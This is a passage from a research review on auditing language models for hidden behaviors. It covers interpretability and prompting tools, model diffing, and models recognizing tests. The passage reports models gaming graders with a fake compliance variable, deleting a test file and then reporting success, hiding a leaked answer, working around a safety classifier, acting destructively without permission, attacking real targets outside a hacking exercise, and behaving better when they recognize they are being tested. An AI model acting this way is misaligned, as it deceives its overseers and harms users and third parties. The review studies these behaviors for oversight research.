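The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering vector, and the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it makes most likely. The tools raised average success only on models that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations and received the same secrecy training, and it fell by three or four points on models with the stricter training.

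The averages include one harmful tool, steering toward honesty, which reduced overall success to 22.3% and was 11 points worse than chat alone on the favorable class. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51% on that class, so the better white-box tools helped more than the averages suggest. Activation oracles and a steering vector built from confessions performed best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any class.

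Which tool won depended just as heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Having the model continue plain text written by a second model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% with the stricter training. Its overall score was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The gap is probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw will write more of them when given plain text to continue. On the hardest class, models trained on conversations with the stricter secrecy training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

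The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The second model could produce inputs that followed up the agent's hints, while the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all worked from the same 50 generic prompts. A latent for criticism of AI laws is unlikely to be active if none of the prompts mention laws. The prompting tools did better in the form the researchers built, but the results don't show that activations contained less evidence.

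Results varied a great deal by behavior. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two prompting tools. The sparse autoencoder helped because it showed latents about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. No white-box tool helped the agent find contextual optimism. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The agent reliably noticed flattery in ordinary replies, without any special tool.

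### Good evidence, poor use of it

The researchers had expected some of these tools to do better, because the tools' output often contained the right clue. They call the shortfall the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

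Tools could also distract agents from better ideas. Some agents received summaries of conversations that Petri, the automated auditing framework, had already held with the target. When the target was a model that defers to users, these agents found the behavior in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they asked fewer questions of their own, and when the target had strong views on animal welfare, they found this in only 37 of 64 runs instead of 60. Steering models toward honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on the false leads.

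Agents sometimes saw the right clue but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Agents also misinterpreted clues in plain text. Petri's summaries described one model becoming more and more peppy as a conversation went on, but agents reported this as sycophancy.

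A stronger investigator would presumably waste less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available now. But the gap affects prompting tools as well as white-box ones, so a better agent wouldn't necessarily change how they rank. The scoring rule also counted an audit as a success if any one of ten guesses was right, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to wrongly flag a sound model.

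### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Crosscoders are one tool for model diffing, or comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. The comparison narrows the search because researchers can ignore anything the two versions share. Marks and colleagues briefly tried a related method on their model and found it ineffective, but simpler comparisons have since done well on planted flaws.

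An earlier method by Minder and colleagues averages the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text and reads off the words that this difference favors. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs instead. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each token v after some text x, they compute

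Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's logit − original model's logit

They do this across a large sample of web text and count how often each token's logit is among those that rose the most. Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model on false claims about baking, and the original and fine-tuned versions both read "The weather today is".

| Next word | Original logit | Fine-tuned logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
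| sunny | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| cold | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| cake | −3.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

The fine-tuned model is still about 270 times more likely to write "sunny" than "cake", so an auditor who read its replies would notice nothing. But "cake" has the largest increase, and if that happens in thousands of unrelated passages, the auditor knows to investigate how the model treats cake.

Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words this way than with activation differences, and an auditing agent that received the words made better guesses. This held even when two-thirds of the fine-tuning data was ordinary text. On models with planted biases, one pass without any target turned up words related to more than a third of the biases. The method needs the full list of logits from both versions, but not activations or weights. A developer has those logits, but an ordinary customer usually doesn't.

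*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) compares a white-box and a black-box method more closely by testing both on the *AuditBench* models. The white-box method takes the change that fine-tuning made to each table of weights, splits it into simple patterns, and keeps only the largest. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline on models trained on conversations. The black-box method generates text while exaggerating the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' logits, so that suppressed words come out. It matched the white-box method and also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

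Diffing is therefore a strong way to search when auditors don't know what they're looking for, but its success so far gives them little reason to examine internals rather than outputs. It also can't expose a flaw that the earlier version already had.

### What planting leaves behind

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one because the training that creates it is concentrated. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects detection. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. Each quirk was planted in seven ways, with the training adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering,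 the logit lens and a variant of the logit lens.

The seven methods produced very different results, and the models that were easiest to read for one quirk were often not the easiest for another. In the most realistic method, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data, instead of adding the quirk afterward. Activation oracles usually did worst, or nearly so, on models trained this way.

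The researchers also used the quirky models as teachers. They trained an unmodified model from a different family on a teacher's replies until it had the quirk too. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the students. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had been trained on pairs of better and worse replies. A student is trained only on its teacher's replies, which may be why it doesn't pick up the traces that artificial training data left in the teacher.

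So two models can show the same quirk equally often while the same tool finds it easily in one and almost never in the other. These models have only about a billion parameters, and a fondness for Italian food is a different kind of behavior from deception. Still, the result should lower confidence in any white-box success that was shown with only one way of planting a flaw. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common precaution, doesn't reliably fix the problem. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two, easier in two, and made no difference in four.

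Planting a behavior can also make a model harder to interpret. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training can damage a model. One of the cake models repeated itself in ordinary chat. They reexamined 19 models with the three quirks above and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between the lens's performance and scores on a test of general knowledge. They list eleven earlier studies of planted flaws and find that none fully reported whether ordinary chat had suffered, although *AuditBench* does check how well its models follow instructions. To reduce the damage, they average the planted model's weights with the original's. This also weakens the planted behavior, so they stop while it is still strong enough to study. Planting can therefore bias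 a tool's results upward or downward, depending on the tool and the damage.

Researchers can study odd behavior that arises by itself instead of planting flaws. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an agent look for such behavior in replies to real users' prompts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

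Bazzani and Mossing reported that activation-based tools (an activation oracle, an activation verbalizer and a sparse autoencoder) didn't help agents that had already read the transcript predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. The result held for two target models and for agents built on models from three leading companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, so weak agents are unlikely to explain it.

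Karvonen and colleagues think these tools do better on planted flaws because such flaws appear in the activations as something out of place. When a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for an active concept that the conversation never mentions. In the random-number case, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools described both the prompt and the behavior but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behavior, the verbalizer's descriptions stated the cause outright only 0.6% of the time.

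The experiment gives the agents the behavior and a possible cause, so it doesn't test open-ended search. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviors were simple mistakes or odd choices, and that models may have a more distinct representation of something like deceiving a grader. A hidden objective could well resemble the secret word more than the renamed inputs, but that is an assumption about real flaws that tests on planted ones can't confirm.

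### Flaws that come out in conversation

Planted flaws can favor prompting too. If a model will explain its own behavior, an auditor who asks the right question doesn't need its activations, and a white-box tool's success on that model isn't evidence that the tool was necessary. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark, *Pando*, to separate cases where asking is enough from cases where a white-box tool helps. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently give a false one. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

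They also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Even for an ideal predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the predictor already has from the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new facts. If the model has already explained its rule fully, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 (in natural units), the gain is at most 0.05, or five percentage points.

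When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by three to five points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, not which ones the model was using. The results support the argument for internals where it matters most, when a model's own account can't be trusted, but the gain was small. The models may also have been impaired, since Wang and colleagues tested 80 of those trained without explanations and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's.

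The *AuditBench* models fall somewhere in between. They rarely admit to their planted behaviors, but they still flatter or defer to the auditor, or promote themselves, because their secrecy training taught them to deny the behavior, not to stop it. Auditors have had less success with models that deliberately do badly at certain tasks, since their bad answers can look just like honest failures. Kocher and colleagues describe a game in which two of five models did this, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

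## Whether behavior is still informative when models recognize tests

A scored test for flattery is useful only if the assistant behaves in the test roughly as it will with real users. This is harder to assume with recent models because they often recognize tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is verbalized if the model mentions the test in its reply or written reasoning, and unverbalized if only its activations indicate it.

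Suppose an assistant flatters people in ordinary use but holds back whenever a conversation looks staged. It will pass a flattery test made up of staged-looking conversations, and so will an assistant that never flatters anyone. Adding more of these conversations won't help distinguish the two.

Developers have already lost results because models recognized tests. One of Anthropic's test suites tempts a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic declined to give full results for this suite in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety). According to the company's explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the model had often said it was being tested in all three kinds of scenario, and Anthropic expected that it also recognized the tests when it didn't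 say so.

### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had faced the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it described as its most aligned model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. These features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features by steering, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

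Google DeepMind reports that in this work, measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when the researchers steered the model by subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness. The most effective direction came from a single contrastive pair, not from a sparse autoencoder.

The experiment shows that the perfect score was fragile, but the 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, where few people stage elaborate temptations. The 8% also comes from whichever of several vectors had the largest effect, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate the effect. Anthropic's system card reports the effects on staged temptations separately from those on longer conversations with an auditor, so a reader doesn't have to rely on one kind of scenario.

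The blogger Zvi argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for the model's better results. The model also improved on tests it had no way to recognize, because they contained nothing it couldn't have seen in real use. This is a good argument, and it needs no access to internals. But it covers only misbehavior that can come up in an ordinary-looking conversation, and the most alarming kinds usually need an unusual setting.

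### Reading awareness from activations

Anthropic measured unspoken awareness more systematically in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. The *System Card* (2026) describes how researchers applied an activation verbalizer and a probe to automated audits. They first removed any audit that told the model it was in a test or mentioned evaluation. They then had the verbalizer describe the activation at the end of the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. A grader checked each description for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

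In total, 83.0% of turns showed no sign of test awareness, verbalized or unverbalized. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unverbalized. Awareness was particularly common in some scenarios, including those that threatened the model with shutdown or gave it a lot of autonomy in high-stakes situations.

In one of the audits, the model played an assistant for a credit union. The user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts, then made remarks that hinted at suicide. The model gently offered crisis-line numbers, and its written reasoning discussed a person who might be in distress. The verbalizer, however, described the exchange as an AI safety test that graded the assistant against a rubric. The reply had no faults, and a tester who had only the text would have counted it as evidence of how the model treats real people in distress.

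For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own use of the model for coding. Only seven, or roughly 0.3%, showed awareness of being tested, all of it unverbalized. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. But the comparison is imperfect because the audits are full of shutdowns, crimes and moral dilemmas, while most coding sessions are dull. A fairer one would use equally dramatic real conversations, where Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common.

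The researchers built the probe from a difference of means between prompts that framed a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without that framing. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's judgments. The researchers are more confident in cases that both instruments flagged, such as the credit-union conversation. That is reasonable for single examples, but the overall rate remains uncertain. Verbalizers invent details and have missed suspicions that a model was writing down at the time, so the true rate could be lower or higher than 7.6%.

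### Turning the awareness down

We can know that a model recognizes a test without knowing whether it would have behaved differently otherwise. To find out, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview with three contrastive vectors. These represented the differences between agents that recognize a test and agents that don't, between monitored and unmonitored outputs, and between agents that act differently when observed and agents that don't. The researchers subtracted each vector at about the greatest strength that didn't produce garbled or strange replies.

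The researchers also used control vectors to check that steering by itself wasn't causing any change. They built these from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Subtracting the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, while the controls had small or statistically insignificant effects.

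Steering increased the model's cooperation with people trying to misuse it more than any other kind of misbehavior. Cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator rose less. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it even after steering. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

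This is fairly reassuring about deception, with two reservations. First, steering reduced the model's awareness of being tested but may not have removed it. If the model still recognized many of the tests at the highest usable strength, the experiment understates how differently it would behave if it recognized none.

The second reservation concerns the increase in misuse, where the experiment may overstate the effect. Prompts about recognizing a test are often also about noticing that something is off. Suppose activations have three entries, for recognizing a test, suspicion of the user's motives, and trains. The awareness vector is (2, 1, 0), because the examples of recognizing a test also involve some suspicion. A user now asks for help with a fraud, and the activation is (2, 2, 0).

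| Steering | Activation afterward | Recognizes a test | Suspects the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract the awareness vector | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract a control vector of the same length | (2, 2, −2.24) | 2 | 2 |

The model may now help with the fraud because it suspects the user less, and it might have refused a real fraudster as firmly as a simulated one. The control vector can't rule this out because it doesn't change suspicion. The flattery direction that also tracked length had the same weakness. A more informative control would be a vector for suspicion of users, built from conversations unrelated to tests. If subtracting it raised misuse as much, awareness would not be needed to explain the increase.

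Anthropic's results fit this explanation, since misuse rose far more than deception. But they also fit the simpler explanation that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing whether it will refuse.

### Newer models

Models released since then recognize tests at least as readily. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model verbalized awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behavior. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the rates of awareness as significant and notes that the models don't always verbalize it.

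Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that verbalized awareness in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models. The researchers also had an investigator agent with a verbalizer read transcripts, mostly from an early version, that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model seemed to think it was in a test, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think that the environment was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. Because the transcripts were selected for being concerning, they can't show how common either pattern is.

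The next release was Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A judge scored this model's awareness in each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice. The figures below for the four later models come from cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

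| Model | Unit counted | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Turns in audits | 7.6% |
| Opus 5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more | 43% |

The first row isn't comparable with the rest because it counts turns rather than conversations. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a ten-turn conversation would have a 55% chance of showing it at least once. About 29% of Mythos Preview's conversations showed unverbalized awareness. The rate did rise among the last four models, but gradually.

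The main complaint in cheema's post is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts by the judge's criteria, but the reader doesn't learn whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is higher than the 43% but doesn't contradict it, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

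### How far awareness distorts a score

Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests. It misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognize a test and at rate s when it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r + a × s

If the model never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, s is 0. If r is 1%, recognizing 7.6% of tests lowers the measured rate to 0.92%, and recognizing 43% lowers it to 0.57%. Neither error would change many decisions about releasing a model.

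But the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognize every test. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 tests give it a chance to resist shutdown, and that it would resist in 10 of them if it didn't recognize them as tests. If it recognizes exactly those 50, it recognizes only 5% of all the tests, but the measured rate of resistance falls from 1% to zero. In Mythos Preview, awareness was concentrated in scenarios like these. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores there and elsewhere, but a model that behaved well because it recognized the tests would also score well. An average awareness rate is therefore of little use to an auditor without a breakdown by scenario.

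The difference between r and s matters most, and researchers can estimate it without examining the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a coding environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
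|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line revealing the test hardly affected the older model, but it reduced the newer model's measured rate to about a fifth of the original. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work in one environment. The line may also act as a hint to behave, which isn't quite the same as a model working out for itself that it is in a test.

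In a second check from the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on a benchmark of such traps, about 10% of the time against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, so much of its improvement may be limited to traps it can recognize. This finding was behavioral, and the method resembles the one Zvi argued for with Sonnet 4.5, which was to look for tests that the model can't tell from ordinary work.

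### Written reasoning as evidence

If scores are unreliable, a tester might read the model's written reasoning instead. That worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning revealed why it was avoiding shutdown. It works less well when the text leaves out what drives the behavior. A model may decide before it starts writing, so that the text only justifies the decision. In some of the Fable 5.1 transcripts, the model debated a harmful action at length, although the verbalizer's output suggested it had already decided to take that action. A model may also do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

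AISI's recent tests suggest that models are getting better at keeping their reasoning out of the text they write. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts, and AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

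A model that can reason without writing doesn't necessarily do so when it matters, and long tasks still require a good deal of writing. Written reasoning remains a good source of hypotheses, as it was in the Gemini study. Finding nothing suspicious in the text is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models can do more without writing.

### Misbehavior in a test still counts

A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. An incident in July 2026 shows why testers shouldn't discount bad behavior in such a test just because the model knew nobody would get hurt.

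AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

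A tester who excused the attacks because the model called its targets simulated would have excused attacks on real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model writes about simulations. The case also suggests that "the model believed it was a test" oversimplifies, because a model can represent a situation as a test at one moment and as real at another, depending on which is convenient for the task.

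Improved behavior is harder to interpret than misbehavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better in the replayed exercise, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of the test. Scores from the exercise can't settle the disagreement, because either cause would improve them.

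### Can behavior still lead?

People who favor starting from internals can argue that researchers should no longer start from behavior. If a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, the tester sees no puzzling behavior to investigate, so a method that depends on finding one can't begin. More capable models will presumably recognize more tests and say so less often.

Pragmatists read the same events differently. Researchers discovered that Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being tested because the model wrote about it. That gave them a concept they could name, so they built a vector for it from contrasting prompts and used the vector to see how the model would behave without that awareness. In the pragmatists' view, behavior revealed the problem, and a simple white-box tool handled it without a full account of the model's internals.

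The second reading is closer to what happened, but "handled" is too strong. The probe and the verbalizer barely agree on when Mythos Preview was aware of being tested. The steering experiments have uncertain side effects and may leave much of the awareness in place. Noël also found, in smaller models, that probe directions for evaluation awareness depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to derive them. But these are faults in the tools for studying internals, so they aren't reasons to start with internals. An internals-first search also has the same problem with staged tests, because a dictionary trained on staged conversations describes how the model represents staged conversations.

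Unverbalized awareness weakens the claim that behavior should prevail when the two kinds of evidence conflict. If a model passes a shutdown test but two independent readouts indicate that it recognized the test, the tester should give the pass little weight and look for a situation that the model can't tell from real use. Records of real use are the best source of such situations because nobody has to make them realistic. But the records contain few extreme situations, and a developer can't collect them before the model is in use.

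Sonnet 4.5 was also an easy case because it wrote down its suspicions that it was being tested, which gave researchers examples to check their tools against. A model that never mentioned tests would provide no such examples. Researchers could still tell it that some conversations are tests and check that a probe identifies them, but they couldn't directly confirm that the probe also works when the model concludes on its own that it is being tested.

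## Safety findings from internals, and whether behavior would have shown them

The case for starting from internals would be much stronger if researchers had found a danger that way in a real model and could show that studying its behavior would have missed it. Most of the recent findings that might qualify come from Anthropic, which examines its models' internals before release and publishes some of what it finds. Another came from OpenAI in 2025, and a few come from older work on known weaknesses.

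### What a clear case would look like

When people say that interpretability "found" a problem, they may mean that it revealed, explained or measured the problem. An explanation or a measurement can be valuable, but it doesn't show that researchers should have started with internals.

A clear case has to meet three conditions. The discovery must be undirected, meaning someone noticed the property without having set out to look for it. Researchers must have confirmed it with a behavioral test or an intervention. Finally, the property must be hidden, meaning a competent search of the model's outputs, written reasoning and training data would have missed it.

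Behavioral tests can confirm a flaw that they would have been unlikely to find, because checking for a known flaw is much easier than searching for an unknown one. For example, random tests would almost never trigger a flaw that depends on thirty properties of a conversation at once. But if a researcher learned the combination from the model's internals, a tester could confirm the flaw in a single conversation.

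A competent search would have a strong language model read the same transcripts, and would let investigators edit prompts and search the training data. It would get as much time as the white-box search did. It would also be blind, because a suspicious line looks obvious to anyone who already knows what it means. The studies behind the candidates don't include a comparison of this kind, so any verdict on whether a property was hidden is partly a guess. (The planted objective that one auditor found through a latent is an exception, and it wasn't hidden, because another team found it without using the model's internals.)

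### Monitoring a model during training

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder latents to look for problems, the first time it had done so at this scale. The researchers began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend). An automated pipeline wrote contrasting examples of each concept and used them to find matching latents. The researchers also added some latents they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

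The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest activity in each one. They flagged a transcript if any latent's value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Each latent would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts at this threshold, and with 50 unrelated latents, about 40% would be flagged by at least one, so the flags needed a lot of filtering. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. They then kept the groups that showed notable or concerning behavior and read the worst ones themselves.

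In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored and found the grading criteria. A latent for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another, the model couldn't finish a task with the web browser it had been given, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran commands from there. Anyone reading these transcripts could have seen what the model did.

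In a third episode, the task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. The workaround looked sensible and solved the task, but a latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally important, and that this behavior might generalize to other situations.

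A reader of the text would probably have missed that concern. But Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the latent, or testing whether training on such episodes has the feared effect. The label may also be misleading, because the latent could have been responding to something about destroying files. The model's guilt is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

The monitoring pipeline was also unlikely to produce a clear case of a problem that behavior would not have shown. Most of its latents came from a list of named concepts, and its last filters kept transcripts in which a reader could see something wrong. Those filters would probably have discarded transcripts in which a dangerous property left no trace in the text. The pipeline can still direct attention to a few transcripts out of a great many, and Anthropic did sometimes fix training problems that it revealed.

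### Accidents and intentions

Internals can also change how researchers interpret misconduct they can already see. In one internal coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without mentioning the leak. It also widened its confidence interval, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

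No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active afterward. A developer would want to know whether the model looked for the answer deliberately, and the text alone may not show this. But inactive latents are only weak evidence that it didn't, since every known dictionary is incomplete. The cover-up, the more serious part, was in the model's written reasoning.

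In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this, although the text mentioned none of these. Descriptions from an activation verbalizer were milder, suggesting that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

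If that is correct, an alarming label doesn't establish an alarming intention. The same caution applies to the guilt latent and to Anthropic's later statement in the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic reports there that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions to further a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The actions were visible without any analysis of internals. Evidence of awareness could still affect how a developer responds, because a model that doesn't recognize a boundary may need different training from one that recognizes it and crosses it anyway.

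### Unspoken reasoning about graders

The Mythos Preview card describes two training episodes in which the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned something the model never wrote. In one, the model was asked to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. Descriptions of the activations at that point called the variable a "compliance marker" and referred to misleading an automatic checker, though the model's own text didn't discuss a checker.

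In the other episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions for about 10% of the tokens referred to grading, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests.

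These episodes come closer to a clear case than most. Nobody asked the verbalizer about graders, so the idea could have come up without prompting, although reward hacking was already on Anthropic's list of concerns. The reasoning was also missing from the text. But the episodes lack confirmation. Anthropic didn't test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did, and its sparse autoencoders showed no latents specifically about graders, though a latent for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion.

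Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because it mentioned grading at so many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoders were too small to have learned the relevant latent. That may well be right, but one could explain away almost any disagreement between the two tools the same way.

A simpler explanation is that the verbalizer, itself a language model, may have inferred these descriptions from the context stored in the activations. Most people who saw an unused variable that marked a script as free of macros would guess that it was there to fool a checker, and the verbalizer may have inferred the same. In the second episode, the context included instructions telling the model that most of its reward depended on the failing tests. Mentions of grading at many tokens don't rule this explanation out, because all of those tokens share the same context.

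Researchers could test this by giving the model the same task without the sentence about reward and checking whether the descriptions still mention grading. They could also suppress a direction that represents being graded and see whether the false marker disappears. If it did, that would show that the hidden reasoning affected the model's behavior. But anyone reading the transcript could still see the false marker and the deleted file, so only the explanation would be hidden.

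Anthropic looked at the same phenomenon in Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied's company blog (2026), which summarizes the model card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking showed hidden awareness of being graded, compared with about 3% in real use. This awareness mainly affected how the model presented its work, such as whether it added caveats, rather than the code itself. If these figures are right, the two earlier episodes were not isolated, though by then Anthropic was measuring a concept it had already named.

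### Calm models and destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. To find out what contributed to this, Anthropic's researchers took real internal coding sessions and cut each one off just before the destructive action. They then had the model continue, both without steering and with steering vectors for emotions, personality traits and latents that seemed likely to matter. They derived the emotion vectors from activations on stories whose characters felt each emotion.

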